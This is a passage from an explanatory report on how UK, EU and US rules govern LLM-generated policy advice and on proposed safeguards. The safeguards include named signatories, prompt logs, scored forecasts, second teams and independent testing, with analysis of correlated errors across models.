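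In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to take over the West Coast main line from Virgin Trains. A bidder could look attractive by promising large payments late in the contract, so the department required riskier bidders to guarantee larger loans. Officials calculated the loans with a model designed for another purpose. Its results were in constant prices, which leave out inflation, but officials treated them as the cash sums bidders would need. At 3% inflation, something that costs £100 million today will cost about £147 million in 13 years, so this mistake made the loans much too small.

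Virgin took the department to court, and officials found the error while preparing their defence. Ministers cancelled the competition in October, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more. Officials had misread the model's output, so the loans would have been wrong even if the model had no bugs.

Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed models across government. In 2013 he reported that departments relied on more than 500 "business-critical" models, in which an error could do serious damage. He recommended that each model have one named senior owner and that papers for ministers summarise how analysts had checked the results. Government analysts turned his findings into a manual, the Aqua Book, in 2015.

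The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides responsibility among four roles:

- the commissioner asks for the analysis and must understand its limits;
- the analyst designs it and carries it out;
- the assurer checks it;
- the approver confirms that the checks were good enough.

A team can fill any of these roles, but one person is accountable for each. The analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The assurer checks that the calculation is correct and that it suits its purpose. The franchise model needed the second check. Analysts should keep a log of who made each assumption, why, and who approved it. With this log, a forum could trace who contributed what to advice like that of June 2021.

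Each department's accounting officer, usually its top civil servant, answers to Parliament for these arrangements. Auditors can investigate, but the Aqua Book sets no penalty, and many of its provisions apply on a "comply or explain" basis. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models every year. They may leave a model out if the policy is still being developed, or if people might change their behaviour after learning about it. An epidemic model could meet both conditions at the height of a crisis, when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

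Compliance has been uneven. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found in January 2022 that many departments still had no up-to-date public list, nearly nine years after Macpherson's review. The Department for Education responded better to a 2023 error in which officials overstated the following year's school funding by about £370 million. It published an independent review that, according to the Government Analysis Function, praised the team for taking responsibility. This came close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although the department commissioned the review itself.

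The Aqua Book probably covers a policy memo written by an LLM, because it defines analysis as collecting, handling and interpreting information for use in decisions. It treats most AI as a "black box" and recommends extra testing by subject experts, automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews. But a policy official is unlikely to think of asking a chatbot a question as commissioning analysis. In that case, nobody will appoint an assurer or notice that one is missing.

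### The statistics regulator's limited reach

The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics requires producers of official statistics to be trustworthy, use sound methods and serve the public's needs. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which criticised the Covid inquiry over the 23,000 figure, can withdraw a statistic's accreditation or publish a critical letter, but it cannot fine anyone or force a minister to correct a claim.

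The code covers official statistics such as the inflation rate, but not most modelling for ministers. Other bodies can follow it voluntarily, and the regulator's parent body, the UK Statistics Authority, has published guidance on applying its principles to models. The regulator can also comment on how ministers use numbers. It had no power to check the out-of-date worst-case curve before Patrick Vallance showed it, but days later, in November 2020, it publicly criticised the government for not promptly publishing the data behind its claims.

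If a minister misquoted the unemployment rate because an LLM had invented a figure, the regulator could therefore point out the error. It would have much less to say about an LLM's recommendation to cut unemployment benefit, even if the reasoning were poor.

### Independent challenge in banks

Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose on loans and investments. In 2011 American regulators told them to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand the model, are independent of those who built it, and have enough influence to get it changed. Few checks on policy advice meet all three conditions. An official who reviews an LLM's memo may have the knowledge and the independence but no power to stop the minister from using it.

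Such guidance does not guarantee good checks. A year later, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London, partly because a new model understated the risk. A spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. Regulators fined the bank about $920 million over the losses and its poor controls.

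The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge. It recommends that banks validate a model before its first use, by examining its assumptions and comparing its results with real outcomes, and then keep monitoring it. It also recommends that banks consider the combined risk from several models that share an assumption. The epidemic models of June 2021, for example, shared an assumption about the school holidays.

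The new guidance is weaker in other ways. It states that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises it, so a bank has less reason to keep a separate team of validators. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve also excluded generative AI, including LLMs, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to choose their own controls for it.

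British rules are stricter. Since May 2024, principles applied by the Bank of England's regulatory arm have required larger banks to have their models independently validated and to make a named senior manager responsible for the risks. The British definition of a model includes systems with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can cover an LLM. Regulators can also punish individual managers. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620, although this was over a failed computer migration, not a modelling error.

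None of these rules apply to government departments. A British bank that used an LLM to help decide on mortgages would need an independent validator, but the Treasury could use the same LLM to advise the chancellor on housing policy without one.

### Reasons that survive a court

In the United States, people harmed by a federal regulation can ask a court to examine the agency's reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

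The Supreme Court set out this test in 1983, after the government scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials argued that drivers would detach the belts. The court found that they had given no reason for not requiring airbags instead, and they had to reconsider the decision.

The law professor Cary Coglianese applies the test to AI in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. When asked about the national limit for ozone pollution, ChatGPT confidently recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. Coglianese argues that the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis alone. Officials would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives, including the existing limit, and explain their choice.

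Coglianese does not oppose using AI in such decisions. An agency could rely on a tool it had validated by showing that the tool performs the task well. Deliberately ignoring a tool that had proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary too. But validation requires repeated cases, and the agency basically sets one national standard for each pollutant, so nobody can measure how often a chatbot is right about ozone limits.

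Coglianese also writes that LLMs predict likely words instead of comparing the consequences of different policies. This is less true now, because current systems can build a model, run it and write a full comparison. The point about validation still holds for these systems, because the agency would need some way to show that the comparison was sound.

Courts may not notice an AI's influence, however. Judges review an agency's published reasons and the evidence behind them, and rarely question officials about how they reached a decision. If an LLM recommended 60 parts per billion and then wrote a thorough justification, a court would probably treat it like any other justification. The law therefore protects people less from a decision that an AI chose first and justified well afterward than from one that is poorly justified.

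Judicial review is also limited to final decisions by agencies, so it does not cover internal memos. The president does not count as an agency, so this test did not apply to his tariffs of April 2025, regardless of who suggested the formula.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay for the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, the lawyer Jordan Ascher asks which parts of writing a regulation an agency should give to an LLM. Ascher compares LLMs to junior staff, whose work managers have to check, and proposes not using LLMs where checking the work would take as much effort as doing it. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a draft rule is consistent with one court case, but would have to repeat the research to confirm that it is consistent with every relevant case.

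Policy advice often fails this test, because missing objections are hard to spot. Ascher suggests some precautions that would help:

- ask the LLM the same question several times, since different answers reveal uncertainty;
- ask for the main objections before the conclusion;
- show reviewers the prompts as well as the answers;
- generate no more text than staff have time to check.

The last of these principles would rule out plans like the Department of Transportation's, in which Gemini would do most of the drafting. Ascher views such plans with "extreme skepticism" but acknowledges that a court would not enforce the principles.

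### The EU's AI Act

In European Union law, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Developers must also enable the people in charge to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a caseworker with two minutes for each file may know about the bias and still accept whatever the system recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address the causes of the bias in a system's design and conditions of use. Organisations that use high-risk systems do, however, have a separate duty to put competent, trained people in charge of them. The strictest requirement in the Act's article on human oversight covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance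 from their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border authorities.

National authorities will enforce these rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU postponed many of them that summer. They will now apply to the uses discussed here from 2 December 2027. Under *Article 111*, systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

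The delay makes little difference to policy advice, which is not on the list of high-risk uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* sets out the list, which covers eight areas, including policing, education and access to public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat it as exhaustive and classify a system by the purpose its developer intended. They give these examples, among others:

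| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's care benefits | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports for a caseworker, who must check them | No, because the task is narrow |
| Suggests to a judge how the law applies to a case | Yes |
| Sends a benefits application to the right office | No |

An LLM that helps to decide whether one person receives a benefit is therefore high-risk, but one that advises a minister to abolish the benefit for everybody is not. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the area called "democratic processes" covers tools such as chatbots used to win votes for a candidate, but not general advice to elected officials.

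There is a case for treating the two differently. A claimant may be the only person who would notice a mistake in their file, whereas a parliament can publicly debate abolishing a benefit. But members of parliament may not learn that an LLM supplied the minister's arguments.

Two weaker duties do apply to policy advice. Organisations that use any AI system must take measures to support their staff's learning about it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure that staff knew enough. Organisations must also disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry can easily meet that exception, and the disclosure duty does not cover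 confidential memos because they are not published.

### Registers and instructions for government AI

British departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The record describes what the tool does, who is responsible for it and how people oversee it. This has been required since February 2024, but by government policy rather than law, and there is no penalty for a missing record. Almost a year later, the Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records, though departments have published more since.

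These records describe tools but do not list each time officials use them. Redbox had a record, for example, but the public could not learn from it which ministerial briefings officials had written with Redbox's help. A minister's own use of a consumer chatbot is even less likely to appear in the records, because no department has adopted the chatbot as a tool.

American agencies have more detailed instructions. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses every year. Stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Agencies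 have to test such systems before use, monitor them and keep people in charge. They had 365 days to document that they were doing so, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

If a high-impact system performs badly, the agency is supposed to stop using it until it has fixed the problem. But agencies largely decide which systems count as high-impact, and their chief AI officers can waive some of the requirements. Outsiders have little power to enforce the requirements.

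An LLM's recommendation on an ozone limit could count as high-impact, since the limit affects millions of people's health. An agency could avoid the label by describing the LLM as one input among many, even if its officials had relied on the LLM more than they realised.

An executive order from July 2025 comes closer to regulating overconfidence. It requires agencies to buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies can end a contract if the supplier does not comply. However, the order's main aim was to keep what the administration calls "woke" ideas out of government AI. It sets no measure of calibration, so a model that guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer might still qualify.

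### Uses that no rule covers

The rules are strictest where an LLM affects one identifiable person and become weaker as its advice gets closer to a minister:

| Use of an LLM | UK | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to decide one person's benefit claim | Transparency record | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Testing, monitoring and human oversight |
| Drafting a regulation and its justification | Aqua Book, for any analysis | Staff training | Courts can review the published reasons |
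| Writing a recommendation for a minister or agency head | Aqua Book, if officials recognise it as analysis | Staff training | Testing and oversight, if the agency calls it a principal basis |
| Giving a politician a private second opinion | No specific rule | Staff training, at most | No specific rule |

For the last two uses, none of these regimes clearly requires officials to tell the decision-maker that an LLM produced the advice. Nor do they require anyone to keep the prompt, check whether rewording it would have changed the answer, or measure how often the LLM's confident answers are right. The UAE's new decree-law goes further than the others for this kind of advice by requiring people to review AI recommendations, but the review can consist of just a signature.

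General laws on public records and freedom of information still apply when a minister consults a chatbot, but they are of little use if nobody saved the conversation, or if the ministry decides, as Germany's digital ministry did, that the minister was not using the chatbot in an official capacity. In Britain, an official who estimates the cost of a new railway must have someone independent check the figures, but no rule written for models or AI requires anyone to check a chatbot's answer when a minister asks it whether to build the railway.

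## Proposed safeguards for AI advisers and the arguments over them

Researchers, think tanks and campaigners have proposed safeguards for AI advice that go beyond existing rules, from naming a responsible official to making sure staff can still work without AI. There seems to be no published trial of the full set in any government, so the case for each rests mostly on argument and on evidence from other settings.

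### The CRAFT principles

One recent full proposal is *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, by Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) of Stellenbosch University in South Africa. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

| Principle | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the LLM is for, choose the model and data deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it |
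| Rigour | Treat its output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the LLM contributed to |
| Fairness | Work out which groups and views the model underrepresents, and consult other sources about them |
| Transparency | Disclose how they used the LLM, in more detail if it shaped the substance than if it only improved the wording |

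A department could adopt all five principles without changing much. Fourie and colleagues do not specify whether officials must keep their prompts, how anyone would discover that an AI adviser was overconfident, or who should test a model before officials use it. They also do not propose having a second team examine the same question, or name a body to enforce the principles. They do make accountability conditional on control and rigour, but do not say how much checking is enough.

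Their own disclosure shows how much discretion this leaves. They report that an LLM helped them collect sources, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit, but they do not name the model or publish the prompts. That seems proportionate for a short policy brief, but a minister reading a memo on school closures would need to know more.

### A named person who answers for the advice

Under one proposal, a single official would sign each AI-assisted memo, and ministers or Parliament could question that official about it. This is meant to address the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. An LLM makes the problem worse because people can also blame the software.

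It is much easier to name an official as accountable for AI-drafted memos than to give that official time to check them. If an official signs 30 such memos a week and each takes two hours to check properly, the checks alone would take 60 hours, so the official will skim most of the memos.

Critics therefore argue that a named person who cannot check the work is accountable only in form. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in *Governing with AI* that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk score in 95% of cases of gender-based violence. The police may have been right to do so, but people who almost always agree with a score offer little protection against its errors. In its AI guidance for officials, the UK government promises "meaningful human control at the right stages". AlgorithmWatch objects that the guidance assumes reviewers can tell which parts the AI contributed. The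 journalist Sam Leith doubts that such control can be more than an aspiration, and points to the Post Office scandal, in which officials trusted faulty accounting software and ruined innocent people's lives.

This criticism is convincing when only a signature is required, but weaker when the person who signs has the expertise, time and authority to reject the advice. A department could test whether its signatories really check the advice by planting errors in a few drafts, counting how many they catch, and removing any they miss before the drafts reach a minister.

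### A dated record

Conversations with chatbots often leave no record for an inquiry to examine. A useful one would contain the date, the exact prompt, any attached documents, the model's version, the full answer and the changes officials made to it. Saving the prompt alone is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer next time, and the company may have withdrawn the model before an inquiry begins.

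A test by AlgorithmWatch shows why the exact wording of a prompt matters. It asked an LLM to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to a research institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. In the model's answer, one reason for doubt was that the argument didn't match its supposed source. Many people would see that mismatch as a reason to rate the argument higher, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be unusually strong. An official who saw only the rating could not have known that the name had affected it.

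*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that puts records of a model's training, testing, approval and use in a single chronological log, with extra fields for verifying the entries later. A common way to make entries verifiable is to give each one a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would then have to recalculate its code and every later one.

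Records are cheap to store, but they may discourage people from thinking freely. A minister who expects journalists to read every half-formed question may ask fewer questions, or ask them on a private phone. AlgorithmWatch, which favours keeping records, also warns that they may become paperwork that nobody uses. A narrower duty could cover only AI output that reaches a formal submission, with an auditor reading a random sample. But it would not cover habits like the German digital minister's, which come before any submission exists.

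### Predictions logged in advance and scored

Overconfidence is hard to notice in a single piece of advice, so departments could require each AI-assisted memo to include several factual claims with probabilities and deadlines. Someone outside the team that wrote the memo would store the claims, check them after the deadlines and calculate the Brier score. Officials would need time to write precise claims and look up the outcomes, but five claims in each of 40 memos would give a department 200 results, enough to reveal serious miscalibration.

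No government seems to have published such scores for policy advice, and the nearest evidence comes from public forecasting questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, scored GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, against 0.08 for the combined forecast of a human forecasting community (lower is better). These models are now old, so the gap is a poor guide to current systems. The scoring also showed that all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, a fault that no single answer could have revealed.

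Advisers can improve their scores by choosing easy claims. An adviser who is 99% sure that hospitals will admit at least one flu patient this winter will score almost perfectly and tell the minister nothing useful. Someone else should therefore choose the claims and compare the results with a simple baseline such as last year's figures. Even then, a good record on hospital admissions may lead a minister to put too much trust in the same adviser's views on closing schools, which depend partly on values that nobody can score.

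### Stated confidence and assumptions

Because an LLM's fluent style hides the weak parts of its advice, a memo could include a probability for each main conclusion, the assumptions behind it, and a note on which assumptions would change the recommendation if they were wrong. This adds perhaps a page.

The list should include value judgements as well as facts. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that an LLM's draft may implicitly put some political principles above others. An official who does not notice this may give a minister advice based on priorities the minister rejects.

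However, the model also generates the probabilities and the list, so either may be unreliable. Officials can test a listed assumption by changing it and asking the model again, but they need people who know the subject to notice an assumption that is missing.

### A second team

A memo with one author, human or AI, may contain a mistake that would be obvious to someone who started from different information. A second team could answer the same question without seeing the AI's advice, or write the best case against that advice. The minister would receive both papers and a short note on why they differ.

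This is probably the most burdensome safeguard, because it can double the staff time and delay the decision. Small departments may have only one person who understands the subject. Formal dissent can also become a ritual in which the second team makes predictable objections that everybody ignores. A minister who gets two opinions may choose the more convenient one. The note on why they differ helps, because the minister then has to take a position on a specific disagreement.

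### Why asking several AI systems may add little

Officials who cannot afford a second team may be tempted to ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. Suppose that n systems estimate how many beds a hospital will need. The variance, σ², measures how widely each system's errors spread. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the systems' errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If all the systems are equally uncertain, then:

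variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With five systems and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 0.84σ². The typical error is the square root of the variance, so averaging reduces it by 55% in the first case and 8% in the second. Adding more systems hardly helps in the second case, because the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ², which is 0.8σ² here. As with the epidemic ensembles, averaging cannot remove a bias that every system shares.

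The same formula shows how many independent systems would be equally informative:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five systems with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Using models from three different companies therefore did little to make the errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel in which all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

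| Study | AI systems | Average error correlation | Effective number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 older models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's correlation is high partly because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. This does not affect the studies of judges in the same way, because the questions in those studies already had answers.

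Making models more accurate does not stop them from sharing errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

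A majority vote among models can be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but officials who did not already know the law could not have told which one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can succeed when every model is wrong. All 67 models in that study failed on 5.2% of the problems in a maths test, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

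*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that combining models can still help if their errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. Leaving out Grok 4 hurt the team most. It was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The researchers work for Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasting, and their sample was small, but the result agrees with the formula. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent systems. Yet the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote on the 400 pairs, so greater independence did not make up for including models that were often wrong.

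Officials can learn more from disagreement between AI systems than from agreement, because systems that agree may all have relied on the same outdated document. If two systems give very different answers, at least one is wrong, and somebody should find out why.

### Independent testing before use

Departments often have to choose a model based on the supplier's claims and general benchmarks. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) argued that such benchmarks focus on narrow technical skills and overlook the understanding needed for political and social uses. An independent body could instead test models on realistic policy cases before departments buy them.

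In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose a US commission to compare AI models' judgments with those of citizens. Committees of experts and members of the public would write hypothetical cases and keep them secret until the test. Panels of citizens chosen by lot would study the facts, reach a decision and give reasons. The commission would then measure how closely each model's decisions and reasons matched the panels', and agencies would favour the closest models.

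Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that this rewards similarity to the public rather than good reasoning. If the panel is mistaken, a model that shares its mistake will score higher than one that gets the answer right, and companies may train their models to please panels. On subjects such as abortion there is no single public view to match, so they suggest testing whether a model presents each side fairly. An agency could use their test to assess a model's values but would need a separate one for factual accuracy.

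A factual test should use events that happen after the models' training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared large commercial models with small ones on forecasting questions. On the full set, which included events the models might have read about, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% worse than the large models'. On questions settled after all the models' training had ended, the gap was only 9%, and the average of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50%". Weights learned from earlier questions improved this to 0.241. The models could not search for news, so current systems that have access to it should do better.

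Testing a model on its predictions of future events takes months, and companies may replace the model before the results arrive. Testing it on secret cases is faster, but the cases can leak to the developer during the first test unless the government runs the model on its own computers. A testing body would therefore need a steady supply of new cases, and would have to decide how large a model update must be to require a new test.

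### Publication

Outsiders cannot question AI's role in a decision unless they know it was used. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, from the UK's Government Analysis Function, argues that analysts should routinely say when and how they use AI, so that others can learn from it and find mistakes early. Régis and colleagues recommend public registers of government AI systems, as in Canada, and published assessments of each system's likely effects before it goes into use.

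A label such as "prepared with AI" is easy to add, but AlgorithmWatch asks what readers are supposed to do with it. Readers would learn much more from the prompt, the answer and the signatory's changes. Publishing these would also expose unfinished thinking, and officials who expect immediate publication may write for newspapers instead of for the minister. Releasing the record some weeks after the decision would reduce this problem while still leaving time to hold someone to account, as happened when SAGE's minutes were published three weeks after its September 2020 advice. Some advice, for instance on defence, would have to stay secret for longer, and only auditors or a parliamentary committee could examine it.

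### Keeping staff able to do the work unaided

Safeguards that rely on human judgement will weaken if officials lose the skills to exercise it. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, lists the loss of skills and dependence on a single supplier as risks at every stage of policymaking. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by collecting and summarising evidence, which LLMs now do in seconds. Those officials will later need that knowledge to correct an LLM's draft.

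The think tank suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior staff at first, while testing alternatives such as apprenticeships with senior officials or early postings to front-line services. Staff who can work without AI would also be useful when systems fail. Régis and colleagues describe a 2025 fire at a South Korean data centre that disabled 647 government systems.

Tasks reserved for staff take longer, and the results may be worse than an LLM's. The benefit is also uncertain, because the fear that policy officials will lose their skills rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A department could test this by giving staff a few comparable problems to solve without AI each year and recording whether their results decline.

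### Hospital beds before a winter epidemic

An invented example shows how these safeguards could work together. A country has 1,000 hospital beds available for flu patients. On 1 October the health minister asks whether to open 200 temporary beds for the winter. The head of winter planning will sign the advice.

The planner asks an LLM how many beds flu patients will need at the peak, without mentioning what the minister would prefer, and attaches admissions data from the last five winters. A log stores the prompt, the data, the model's version and the answer. The LLM uses a simple formula:

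beds needed = admissions per day × average stay in days

The AI adviser forecasts a peak of 150 admissions a day and an average stay of six days, so it estimates that 900 beds will be needed. It puts the probability of needing more than 1,000 beds at 25%, lists the six-day stay as an assumption, and advises against the temporary beds. The planner asks four other AI systems, which all estimate between 850 and 950 beds. They all use the six-day figure, which comes from the ministry's published guidance.

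Meanwhile, two analysts who have not seen these answers work on the same question. They also expect about 150 admissions a day, but they phone several hospitals and learn that patients stayed for about eight days last winter because care homes were slow to take them back, so they estimate that 1,200 beds will be needed. The planner sends the minister both estimates and explains that they differ only in the assumed length of stay. The minister opens the temporary beds.

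Before the winter, an official from another department records five predictions from the LLM and from the analysts. At the peak, hospitals admit 140 flu patients a day for an average of 7.5 days each, so they need about 1,050 beds.

| Prediction | LLM | Analysts | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 120 flu admissions on the peak day | 80% | 70% | Yes |
| The peak comes before 10 January | 60% | 60% | No |
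| The average stay in January exceeds seven days | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| More than 1,000 flu patients are in hospital or waiting for a bed on one day | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Staff sickness exceeds 6% in any week before the new year | 40% | 50% | No |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.17 | |

The analysts did much better overall, but two of the five predictions depended on the length of stay, so the LLM lost points twice for one mistake. On the other three, the LLM scored 0.19 and the analysts 0.23. Five predictions from one winter are too few to rank the LLM against the analysts, but they give the ministry a reason to correct its guidance and to ask hospitals about lengths of stay again next year.

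In March an opposition politician asks why 150 of the 200 temporary beds stayed empty. The minister can show that the estimates ranged from 900 to 1,200 beds and explain the choice to prepare for 1,200. Parliament may still decide that the beds cost too much, but it can judge the decision on what the minister knew in October. With only the LLM's memo, the minister would probably have opened no extra beds, and about 50 patients would have had no bed at the peak.

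### Whether and how AI should advise

Tavares, who wants specialised systems to replace general-purpose chatbots in policy work, argues that they should meet the same testing standards as medical AI. In a Swedish study of one such medical use, radiologists working with AI found 20% more breast cancers than radiologists working alone. Researchers could measure this because they had many patients and could confirm the diagnoses. Some policy work can be tested in a similar way, such as estimating how many people will claim a benefit. But nobody can validate a system on hundreds of comparable lockdowns, so requiring validation may permanently exclude AI from the largest decisions. Supporters can accept that result because a hidden error would do the most harm in those decisions, but they would still have to deal with ministers who consult a chatbot privately.

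The Institute for Government disagrees, arguing that the benefits are too large to ignore and that officials should use LLMs under expert supervision. It compares checking an LLM's draft to checking a colleague's, but a colleague can usually explain where a figure came from, and an LLM can make the same mistake in 20 departments on the same day. Régis and colleagues add that waiting until AI carries no risk would also do harm, because public services would fall further behind private ones and lose more of the public's trust. They recommend starting with small projects, measuring the results and abandoning those that fail.

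Others worry that heavy checks would do more harm than good where officials perform worse without AI. The Los Angeles experiment gives this argument some support, since caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots scored 76%, compared with 49% for those without one. If a department's checks took so long that staff could use the chatbot for only half of their questions and had to answer the rest unaided, the overall score would be about 75% even if every checked answer were correct. That is slightly below the result with no extra checks. The same checks could easily be worthwhile for a single decision about a lockdown, where a mistake would do far more harm than the loss of a week of two analysts' time.

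This suggests matching the checks to the stakes and to how easily officials could reverse the decision. Doing that well requires evidence of what AI saves and whether oversight works, and there is little of either. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that claims about AI's savings are shaping public spending without rigorous enough assessment. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports that the institute also found that the UK government lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works. Departments could start collecting that evidence by recording how long each check takes and how many errors it catches.
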